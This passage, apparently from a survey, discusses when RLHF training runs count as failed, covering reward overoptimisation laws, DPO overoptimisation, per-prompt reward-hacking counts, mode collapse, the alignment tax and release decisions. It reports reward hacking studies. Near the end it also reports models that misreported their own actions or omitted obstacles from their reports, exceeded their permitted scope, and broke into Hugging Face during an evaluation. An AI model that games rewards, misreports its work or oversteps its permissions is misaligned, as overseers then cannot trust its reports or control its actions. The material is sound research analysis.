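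Under the reinforcement-learning formula, whatever numbers are chosen, the break-even point is always e (about 2.7) times as far out in d as the peak, and about 7.4 times as far in KL. For best-of-n, the factors are 2 and 4. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run without a penalty that peaked at step 200 would therefore fall back to its starting quality at about step 540.

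The peak is also fairly flat. At 16 nats, more than twice the KL at the peak, the policy still has 90 per cent of its gain, and it doesn't lose half of the gain until about 34 nats. It seems harsh to call a run failed because it ended at 16 nats, whether or not the team saved a checkpoint from the peak.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the possible gain is at most about

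σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(pM) ) )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

Each part of the formula comes from a different limit. With K nats of drift, no policy can raise its average reward by more than σ√(2K), which the ideal policy achieves in the earlier bell-curve example. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. A policy can do no better than choose the highest-reward response among those 2M, and the highest of n draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 log n).

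Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful amount of drift by only 2.3 nats. Once drift exceeds the useful amount, the gain levels off even for a policy that uses the data perfectly, and a policy that is still being optimized for the proxy reward may get worse.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. But they used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the reference policy's responses rather than PPO. PPO typically uses much more KL for the same improvement, so a team can't take its KL limit directly from this formula.

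Aouad and colleagues also use a narrower definition, under which a policy is over-optimised only if its true reward falls. A run whose quality has levelled off while its proxy reward climbs is over-optimised under the definition used here but not under the narrower one.

Another way to delay the decline is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, quality at the end is higher by

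β · d · log k

In the worked example, retraining once at the midpoint would move the break-even point from 55 nats to about 218, if the constants stay the same after retraining and the distances in d add up. The researchers tested neither assumption. In later work, Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

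An imperfect reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selecting among finished samples, in which quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If a reward model overrates every response by exactly 5 points, it still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. The harm depends on whether optimisation makes the responses that the reward model overrates more common.

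### The same decline without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which builds on the formula that expresses the reward through the ideal policy. Substituting that formula into the Bradley–Terry model turns the predicted chance that a person prefers y_w to y_l into

σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

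Here β is the KL coefficient again and σ is the logistic function. The term with Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The team can then train the policy directly on the human comparisons, without PPO or sampling new responses. The method is therefore related to RLHF but isn't RLHF in the strict sense.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained on the Reddit summarisation data, with seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. When β allowed a lot of drift, most of the largest models peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion model got worse almost immediately,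 whereas the 6.9-billion model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fit them about as well as the formula did. The experiment is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but it can't show that the formula's logarithm is the right way to describe that pattern.

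Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the fall in quality, which often came before the models had seen all the training pairs even once, so they had little chance to memorise them through repetition. Rafailov and colleagues suggest instead that many different policies fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, and that some of these policies give high probability to poor responses that appear in none of the pairs.

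These methods also have no separate reward curve to watch. The policy does imply a reward for every response, but that reward's accuracy in predicting human choices was only weakly related to the policy's win rate, as was the training loss. The researchers call reward hacking "not well-defined" for these methods. A definition of failure that requires a rising proxy reward would therefore exclude these runs, even though their quality declines in much the same way as in runs with a separate reward model.

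### Counting failures prompt by prompt

All these curves average over many prompts, so a policy can improve on average while getting much worse on some of them. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looks for such cases by following 64 prompts from one checkpoint to the next, using policies about the size of GPT-2. A Claude model scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and GPT-4o-mini served as a second judge on the same scale. The paper labels each change between checkpoints by whether the reward model's score and the Claude judge's score went up or down.

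The table gives the counts for "aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty. It covers 64 prompts over four intervals between checkpoints, or 256 changes in all.

| Reward model's score | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
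| Same | Same | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

These labels are broader than the definitions used here. "Reward hacking" can apply when nobody has found an error that the policy exploited, and "optimisation collapse" can refer to a single small dip rather than a lasting breakdown.

The 37 cases are 14.5 per cent of the total, the highest share in any setting. In 3 of the 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking between any two checkpoints, but some individual prompts did. For example, with PPO at a KL coefficient of 0.03, 12 of 128 changes on single prompts counted as reward hacking.

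Some of these cases are convincing. At step 1,000, a policy trained with a penalty for uncertain rewards answered a question about tax software by naming H&R Block and TurboTax. By step 1,200 it was recommending "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. An average over 64 prompts could easily hide a drop like this on one prompt.

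The 14.5 per cent is weak evidence for a failure rate, though. Abahana counts a score as changed if it moves by more than 0.00000001, so even meaningless movements in the reward model's score count. Requiring a change of at least 0.2 reduces the reward-hacking cases across all settings from 127 to 86, and the number found in checkpoint averages from four to zero.

Much of the variation in the table may be noise. In 120 of the 256 changes, both scores moved. If each had gone up or down at random, the first four rows would contain about 30 cases each, and the actual counts of 26, 37, 27 and 30 are quite compatible with that. Reward hacking was only slightly more common than the opposite, in which the reward model's score fell and the judge's rose. Any training that changes the responses will make some of them worse by chance, so a few prompts with worse responses don't show that the run failed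 when the average is healthy.

Abahana acknowledges several of these limits, including the small models, the small set of prompts and the lack of human judges. The labels are more useful for deciding which responses to read. Given only the state before each change, a simple statistical model predicted 79 per cent of the reward-hacking cases. But only one in six of its warnings was correct, and the test included prompts from its training data.

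### The missing measure of quality

In 14 of the 31 intervals between checkpoints, one AI judge's average score rose while the other's fell. If the second judge had supplied the labels, any of these intervals labelled as stable alignment would have been labelled as reward hacking, and vice versa. The judges disagreed much less often on single prompts, in 75 of 1,920 changes. The averages probably disagreed more often because many of them moved so little that tiny differences decided their direction.

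Gao and colleagues could say exactly when quality began to fall because they defined quality as the gold model's score. A team training a real assistant has no such score. If it had one that was accurate and easy to obtain, it would train the policy on that score instead of a proxy.

Human comparisons are the usual substitute, but locating a peak takes a lot of them. Near the peak, two checkpoints might win 60 and 57 per cent of their comparisons with the SFT model. The team would need about 2,100 comparisons for each checkpoint for that difference to exceed the usual margin of error. With a few hundred, it could detect a large fall but not where it began.

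Even unlimited comparisons would measure only what the judges prefer. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and that their experiment can't capture this further source of over-optimisation. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation measures. Whether the copying summariser of 2019 counted as a failure depended on whose judgement was measured.

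## Are lost diversity and lost capability failures or costs?

Comparisons between single responses can miss losses of diversity and capability. A policy can win most of its comparisons while giving everyone nearly the same response, and it can improve at conversation while getting worse at translation. Many runs that developers consider successful have had one of these losses, so it matters whether they count as failures or as acceptable tradeoffs.

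### Measuring variety

A policy can lack variety within a prompt, giving nearly the same response each time it gets the same question, or across prompts, giving similar responses to different questions. A policy that gives one fixed, correct sentence for each country's capital has no variety within prompts but plenty across them. The wedding-party model lacked variety across prompts, since different openings led to the same ending.

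Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 responses from the policy. If D is any measure of how varied a set of texts is, then:

- Within-prompt diversity is D for the 16 responses to one prompt, averaged over the 500 prompts.
- Across-prompt diversity is D for a set of 500 responses, one from each prompt.

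They used three versions of D. The first counts the distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second turns each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracts the average similarity between vectors from 1. The third uses a model that judges whether sentences imply or contradict each other, and treats contradictions as a sign of variety.

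None of these measures accounts for quality, so a policy that writes nonsense can score well. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) proposes measuring variety only among responses that are good enough to use. Suppose ten responses from the starting model contain ten ideas, three of them usable, while ten from the trained policy contain five ideas, all usable. Training has halved the number of ideas but raised the number of usable ones from three to five.

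### Why a perfect run still narrows the output

As with the wedding stories, the policy can repeat itself without losing reward. Only the KL penalty favours varied outputs, and a weak penalty can't preserve much variety.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among five metaphors for time, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These are small differences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the best metaphor to the second best only 52 per cent of the time and to the worst 60 per cent of the time. The table applies the formula for the ideal policy to these scores.

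Its last column gives the effective number of metaphors, which is the exponential of the entropy. This number is 5 when all five metaphors are equally common and 1 when the policy uses only one.

| β | Best metaphor | Second best | Worst | KL (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 22% | 16% | 0.01 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 23% | 1% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% | 1.6 | 1.04 |

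At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy almost always uses one metaphor, even though people would barely notice the difference between the top two. Nothing has gone wrong here. The reward model makes no errors, the optimiser works perfectly, and the KL divergence is too small to trigger most alarms.

### Better summaries, but fewer of them

Kirk and colleagues compared an SFT model and an RLHF policy built from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained on summaries of Reddit posts, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and used GPT-4 as a simulated judge. The RLHF policy wrote better summaries than the SFT model, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise.

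But the RLHF model's summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The measure based on contradictions showed no real difference. The loss of variety across prompts was smaller. Best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model caused no such loss across prompts on the measures of wording and meaning, so using a reward model can't fully explain that loss.

The researchers describe a trade-off between diversity and generalisation, meaning performance on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but their evidence for the two sides comes from different tasks. In summarisation, diversity fell, but the quality of the SFT and RLHF summaries dropped by similar amounts when the models moved from Reddit posts to news. RLHF's advantage in generalisation was clearest on instructions with several steps, but initial tests of the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity.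 The researchers suspect that their diversity measures work poorly on long responses.

The formula for the ideal policy predicts that raising the KL coefficient will preserve diversity, but in one set of experiments, raising it lowered both within-prompt diversity and performance. Real runs must therefore lose diversity partly for reasons the formula doesn't capture.

### A famous case that was not RLHF

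Much of the discussion of mode collapse in language models goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the 2022 post that retold the wedding-party story. It focused on OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there was no one answer, often with more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older model davinci, which lacked text-davinci-002's extra training, spread its choices much more evenly.

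In the post's experiments, raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Editing the middle of a response often didn't help either, because the continuation returned to almost the same final sentence.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* wrongly attributed the model's narrow outputs to RLHF. A separate correction by the same author, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, cites OpenAI's description of the training method as "similar but slightly different" and based on the same human feedback data. The method was supervised fine-tuning that included highly rated samples. The post's observations are still valid, but they show that a model can become this narrow without reinforcement learning.

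A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the fine-tuned models'.

A commenter objected that entropy at each token can miss a loss of diversity. A story may have many possible next words at every point and still always end in a wedding. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 harder to steer than its predecessor when writing poetry, because it kept rhyming after being told not to. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports the distinction between variety in next-token predictions and variety in finished outputs. It measures them separately and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them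 differently.

The two Conjecture posts can't show what RLHF does, because they compare finished products whose training OpenAI had not fully described. The controlled comparison by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that RLHF can reduce variety more than supervised training does, at least in short summaries.

### Sameness across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies also resemble one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, they drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

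The researchers say the causes are unclear, but suggest that the models may share sources of training data or have been trained on text that other models wrote. Their study compares finished models rather than one model before and after RLHF, so it can't show how much of the sameness RLHF caused.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the 0.8 similarity threshold needs a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is low. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the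 same request.

They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors for time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5 per cent used a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver, with some responses offering several metaphors. In responses that the original researchers shared, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent. The responses were thus more concentrated on one idea than "two groups" implies, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so nobody knows how often people would have chosen a river.

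Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. This matters when judging whether a training run failed, because a model with a narrow default may still be able to produce the alternatives. For a novelist, having to ask for twenty different openings is an inconvenience, but getting the same opening however the request is worded is a more serious loss.

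### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's losses on public tests are the best-known example of the alignment tax. OpenAI reduced them by mixing pretraining gradients into the PPO updates. In simplified form, the policy then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where z is a piece of text from the original training data and γ sets the weight given to predicting it. The KL penalty applies only to responses to the RLHF prompts, so it gives little direct protection to abilities that those prompts never use. The new term covers a much wider range of text.

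A lower score doesn't always mean a lost ability. SQuAD and DROP measure the overlap between the words of an answer and those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the policy writes "It is Paris", only one of its three words matches, so it scores 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get for "Paris" alone. Training that encourages full sentences could therefore lower a model's score even if it understands the passage as well as before. A team can check for this by asking for one-word answers.

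Chaudhari and colleagues note that RLHF models may lose their calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are right. A policy that concentrates probability on its most likely answers may become overconfident, so a loss of variety can also be a loss of capability.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how RLHF changed the other abilities of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their main experiments used rejection sampling rather than PPO, which often collapsed in their tests. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers trained it on the highest-reward response to each prompt. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning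 improved at first and then declined.

Every remedy they tried recovered some ability at the expense of reward. These included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only small added matrices. Simply averaging the weights of the models from before and after alignment gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

θ is a model's weights, and α sets how much of the aligned model to keep. In PPO runs, larger KL penalties also reduced forgetting, but less than averaging did. Replaying pretraining text, the idea behind OpenAI's remedy, beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on translation or common sense. The researchers think the replayed sample was too small a part of the original 1.2 trillion tokens to cover every ability.

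Averaging can sometimes improve both sides of the trade-off. Lin and colleagues averaged different layers in different proportions for Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and without the scores from before DPO we can't tell how much of the loss averaging recovered. The researchers say their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax. But it may turn a checkpoint that has lost too much capability into a usable model without another run of reinforcement learning.

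### More accurate, but with fewer problems solved

A model can also become more accurate on a task while losing the ability to solve some of the task's problems. Accuracy measures one attempt per question, whereas a team that can check answers automatically may sample hundreds.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, half easy and half hard. The base model solves each easy question in 40 per cent of attempts and each hard one in 2 per cent. Training raises the rate for easy questions to 90 per cent but lowers the rate for hard ones to 0.1 per cent. The table shows the expected number of questions each model solves at least once.

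| Attempts per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 45 |
| 4 | 47 | 50 |
| 16 | 64 | 51 |
| 256 | almost 100 | 61 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, since it is more than twice as accurate, but the base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) saw this kind of reversal in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO on mathematics problems, so these were not strictly RLHF runs. As training went on, they counted the training questions each run had solved at least once, and did the same for an equal number of answers sampled from the base model. The runs were ahead at first but ended up solving fewer questions than the base model. Because the count covers all of training, it doesn't show how many questions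 the final checkpoint could solve.

On unsolved questions, the policy tried fewer different answers than the base model did. This is surprising at first, because GRPO learns nothing directly from a question whose sampled answers are all wrong, so the policy should behave like the base model on those questions. The researchers conclude that concentrating on the right answers to solved questions also makes the policy narrower on others, which is possible because all questions share the same weights.

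Training for longer could also lower scores on new problems. Across four sets of test problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem, the Llama model did worse overall after 700 steps than after 100. The researchers reduced the loss of variety by adding a bonus for rarely seen answers or a penalty for repeating answers within a batch. Versions of both methods also improved accuracy, so at least some of the loss of variety was not necessary for better performance.

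### The case for calling them costs

A developer rarely wants everything the starting model could do. Two customers who ask a support desk how to reset a password should get the same instructions, and they will hardly care if the model's French has got worse. If every such loss counted as a failure, InstructGPT would have failed, even though contractors clearly preferred its responses to GPT-3's.

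Developers can also choose a training method to suit the use. Kirk and colleagues recommend RLHF for chatbots, which have to handle unfamiliar requests. They suggest supervised fine-tuning may be better for writing stories or for generating varied attacks to test another model's safety.

This argument works only if the developer knew about the loss and decided to accept it. A team that never tested translation can't have decided to accept worse translation. The argument is also weaker when the loss is easy to fix. OpenAI changed InstructGPT's training to reduce its regressions rather than treating them as acceptable.

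For creative work, the loss of diversity may outweigh everything that training improved. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that sameness cripples uses such as creative writing, and cites models' refusal to write unrhymed poetry as an example. Someone who wants unrhymed poems gains little from a model whose rhyming poems the average labeller rates higher.

### Setting the limit before the run

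Both views are compatible with treating a loss as a cost while it stays within a limit the team set before the run, and as a failure once it exceeds that limit.

When the team sets the limit matters, because a team that sets it after the run can reach any verdict. Suppose a run lowers a translation score by 3 points, and the team then decides that a loss of 4 points would have been acceptable. The next run lowers the score by 5, and the team raises the limit to 6. No run can fail this way, so passing gives no information about the model.

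Critics can make the opposite mistake by choosing a test after seeing the results. Suppose a healthy model takes 20 independent tests, and noise alone gives each a 5 per cent chance of showing a worrying drop. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent, so a critic who picks out that test can call most healthy runs failures.

If a team learns that its limit was unreasonable, it can change the limit for the next run, but the current run has still failed the test the team set for it.

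The limit also has to fit the use. A policy might give the same password instructions in 15 of 16 attempts and begin 13 of 16 sea stories with a storm. It would pass a support desk's test that required at least 14 matching sets of instructions but fail a novelist's test that allowed at most 4 stories with the same opening, and both verdicts would be correct. A company that sells one assistant to both needs a separate limit for each kind of request, because an average over all requests would hide the difference.

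The support desk can tolerate a loss of variety only among responses to the same prompt. If the policy starts giving password instructions to customers who ask about refunds, it has lost variety across prompts and is useless to both the support desk and the novelist.

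## When is the resulting policy unusable?

The support desk and the novelist want to know whether the new model is worth using, and they don't need training curves for that. The answer depends on what they would use instead. They could use the SFT model, which the team already has, or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several SFT responses. A company with a product on the market can also keep selling its current model and release nothing. A policy can be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another.

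### Beating the SFT model

InstructGPT is a good example of how to measure whether a policy is usable. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred its responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4 per cent of the time (±2 points).

The test prompts came from customers whose data wasn't used in training. A second group of contractors, who had labelled no training data and taken no screening test, also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Many of the prompts were written for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. One limitation is that the judges hadn't written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted.

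For a measured win rate p and N independent comparisons, the usual margin of error is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / N )

A margin of error of 2 points at a win rate of 73.4 per cent implies about 1,900 comparisons. InstructGPT's lead was so large that a few dozen would have been enough to show it was better. Smaller gains take many more comparisons to establish. A team might, for example, require a measured win rate of at least 55 per cent, as in the hypothetical run at the start.

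| Comparisons | Chance that a policy no better than the SFT model passes | Chance that a policy with a true win rate of 58% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 24% |
| 400 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

With 100 comparisons, a team can often reject a usable policy or accept an unusable one. Real tests are noisier than this, because judgements by the same contractor or about the same prompt aren't independent. The margin of error also applies only to the model tested, and another run with a different seed might turn out better or worse.

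Judges also make mistakes, and collecting more comparisons won't correct for them. Random mistakes always pull the win rate towards 50 per cent, so a modest win rate can hide a larger improvement. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which is roughly what we would see if each of them picked the worse response at random one time in six. Under that assumption, a policy that was better on every prompt would win only 83 per cent of comparisons, and InstructGPT's 73.4 per cent win rate would mean that it was better on about 85 per cent of prompts. The assumption is crude, since InstructGPT won 85 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-3, slightly above the 83 per cent maximum. Judges presumably make fewer mistakes when one response is much better.

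### Runs that learn nothing

An untouched copy of the SFT model would pass every test in the previous four sections. Its gradients never spike, its KL divergence from the SFT model is zero, it exploits no errors in the reward model, and it has lost no variety or ability. A run that barely changes the policy passes for the same reasons, and anyone watching the logs for signs of trouble will think the run is healthy.

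Training may barely change the policy because the learning rate is too low, the KL penalty is too strong, or a bug keeps the weights from changing, as with the frozen matrices that Haque and colleagues describe. To illustrate the effect of a strong penalty, suppose the SFT model's reward scores follow the bell curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal policy at β = 10 then gains only 0.1 points of reward and moves 0.005 nats from the SFT model. It would win about 52 per cent of comparisons with that model, and the team would need some 2,400 comparisons to reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points. A better optimiser would not help, because this is already the best policy for that objective.

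Runs in which the reward shows no clear change may be fairly common, since this happened in most of the small-model runs by Haque and colleagues. A team that suspects this problem can briefly train with the same setup but reward only longer responses. If the responses don't get longer, the fault is in the code or the settings rather than in the reward model.

A training run can also make a useful change while its curves stay flat. Suppose the SFT model gives a dangerous response to one prompt in a hundred, and training replaces these responses with good ones and changes nothing else. The KL divergence could be as low as 0.01 nats, and the average reward would hardly move. Even if judges always preferred the safe response, the win rate would be only 50.5 per cent, and confirming that would take about 38,000 comparisons. The team should instead test the prompts that used to produce the dangerous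 responses, because on a general sample of prompts this run would look like one that had learned nothing.

### Beating a few extra samples

Beating a single response from the SFT model is a fairly weak test when the team has a reward model, because best-of-n sampling can do that without any reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reward model ranks responses exactly as people would if they made no mistakes. Take n candidate responses and one extra response from the same model. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one beats all the candidates with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of the n candidates therefore wins with probability

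n / (n + 1)

The last column below adds judges who pick the worse response one time in six.

| Responses sampled | Win rate against a single response, perfect judges | Win rate, judges who make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 61% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 89% | 76% |
| 16 | 94% | 79% |

InstructGPT's 73.4 per cent falls between the rows for 4 and 8 samples. Its real reward model was also wrong in about three predictions out of ten. If quality and reward scores both follow bell curves, allowing for those mistakes raises the number of samples needed to about a dozen. This rough estimate suggests that OpenAI could have got much of InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT model by sampling.

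Best-of-16 sampling uses more compute every time someone uses the model, because it generates 15 extra responses per request. After about 17,000 requests, those extra responses outnumber all the responses generated in InstructGPT's PPO run. The break-even point in total compute comes later, because PPO also has to update the policy and the critic. Even if it came at 170,000 requests, a popular chatbot would soon reach it. A researcher who needs 2,000 summaries once would do better to sample.

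A good prompt can be an alternative that takes even less work. To give GPT-3 a fairer chance, two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's request. They kept the version with the highest reward-model score, and this prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 to 71 per cent. The reinforcement-learning run was still worthwhile, but two hours of work had removed a noticeable part of its apparent benefit.

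The difficulty of this test depends on n, so anyone claiming that a policy beats best-of-n sampling has to state n. A policy that beats best-of-4 but loses to best-of-64 may be an excellent product for a company that can generate only one response per request.

### Good enough to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In some internal tests, the model described its own actions inaccurately, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases.

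According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was nonetheless more capable than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. This improvement may be connected to the fault, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks but may also be more likely to use a tool without permission. Jain said finding the right balance remains difficult.

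OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra but will reportedly keep its base model for later versions of GPT-6, which it plans to train with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

There is no public evidence that RLHF caused the fault. Jain said that OpenAI would look for the root cause, but no findings seem to have appeared by late November 2026. Developers put models like this through several kinds of training, probably including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and any of these could have encouraged the model to overstep its permissions. Nor can the cause be inferred from the planned remedy, since reinforcement learning can correct a fault that began elsewhere.

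OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether it was built on GPT-6.1's base. OpenAI's published safety results, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

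That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2. The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to know whether the model had improved or OpenAI had accepted more of the fault.

A company can also have different standards for internal use and public release. OpenAI describes an alignment check that can block Astra and similar models from internal use, before it considers releasing them. A model could pass that check and still be unfit for customers.

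### A standard that moves

A release standard depends on what the company knows to test for. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when tested without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol had been good enough to release, but it would have looked unacceptable on this later test. OpenAI also released and rolled back the GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, without any change to its weights.

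Competition also changes which policies count as usable. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If that holds up in ordinary use, some customers who were happy with Fable will find it too expensive, even though it works as well as before.

Whether a policy is usable depends just as much on its purpose. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, and both models won fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. A company that only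 needed to sort its email might reasonably have chosen the FLAN or T0 model, even though the contractors usually preferred the SFT model.

Harm also depends on how the model is used. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether a response was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a model that writes toxic text could help someone train a better toxicity detector.

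Comparing the policy with the SFT model is a more stable test than a release standard, because both models stay the same. If the same contractors judged the same prompts again, InstructGPT should still win about 73 per cent of the time, although no leading company would release it as its main product today. A company that raises its release standard every year may shelve more models even as its training becomes more reliable.

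## Has a run failed if an earlier checkpoint was good?

A comparison with the SFT model tests one checkpoint, but a run produces many, so the team has to choose which one to judge. With early stopping, the team ends the run when some measure of quality stops improving. With checkpoint selection, it lets the run continue, saves checkpoints at intervals and picks one afterwards. Either method can produce a good model even if training to the planned end would produce a bad one.

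### Failed, successful or wasteful

The hypothetical run of 1,000 steps succeeded if judged by its best checkpoint, at step 400, but failed if judged by its last. The 600 steps after the peak could be considered wasted compute either way, since they made the model worse.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the wasted compute fraction, the share of GPU time that a cluster spends on jobs after their evaluation scores have peaked. Its scheduling program ends a job once the score has fallen at two evaluations in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. If the win rates had been available during training, the program would have stopped the hypothetical run at step 800, after the win rate fell to 57 and then 46 per cent. That would have avoided the breakdown at step 900 but saved only 200 of the 600 steps.

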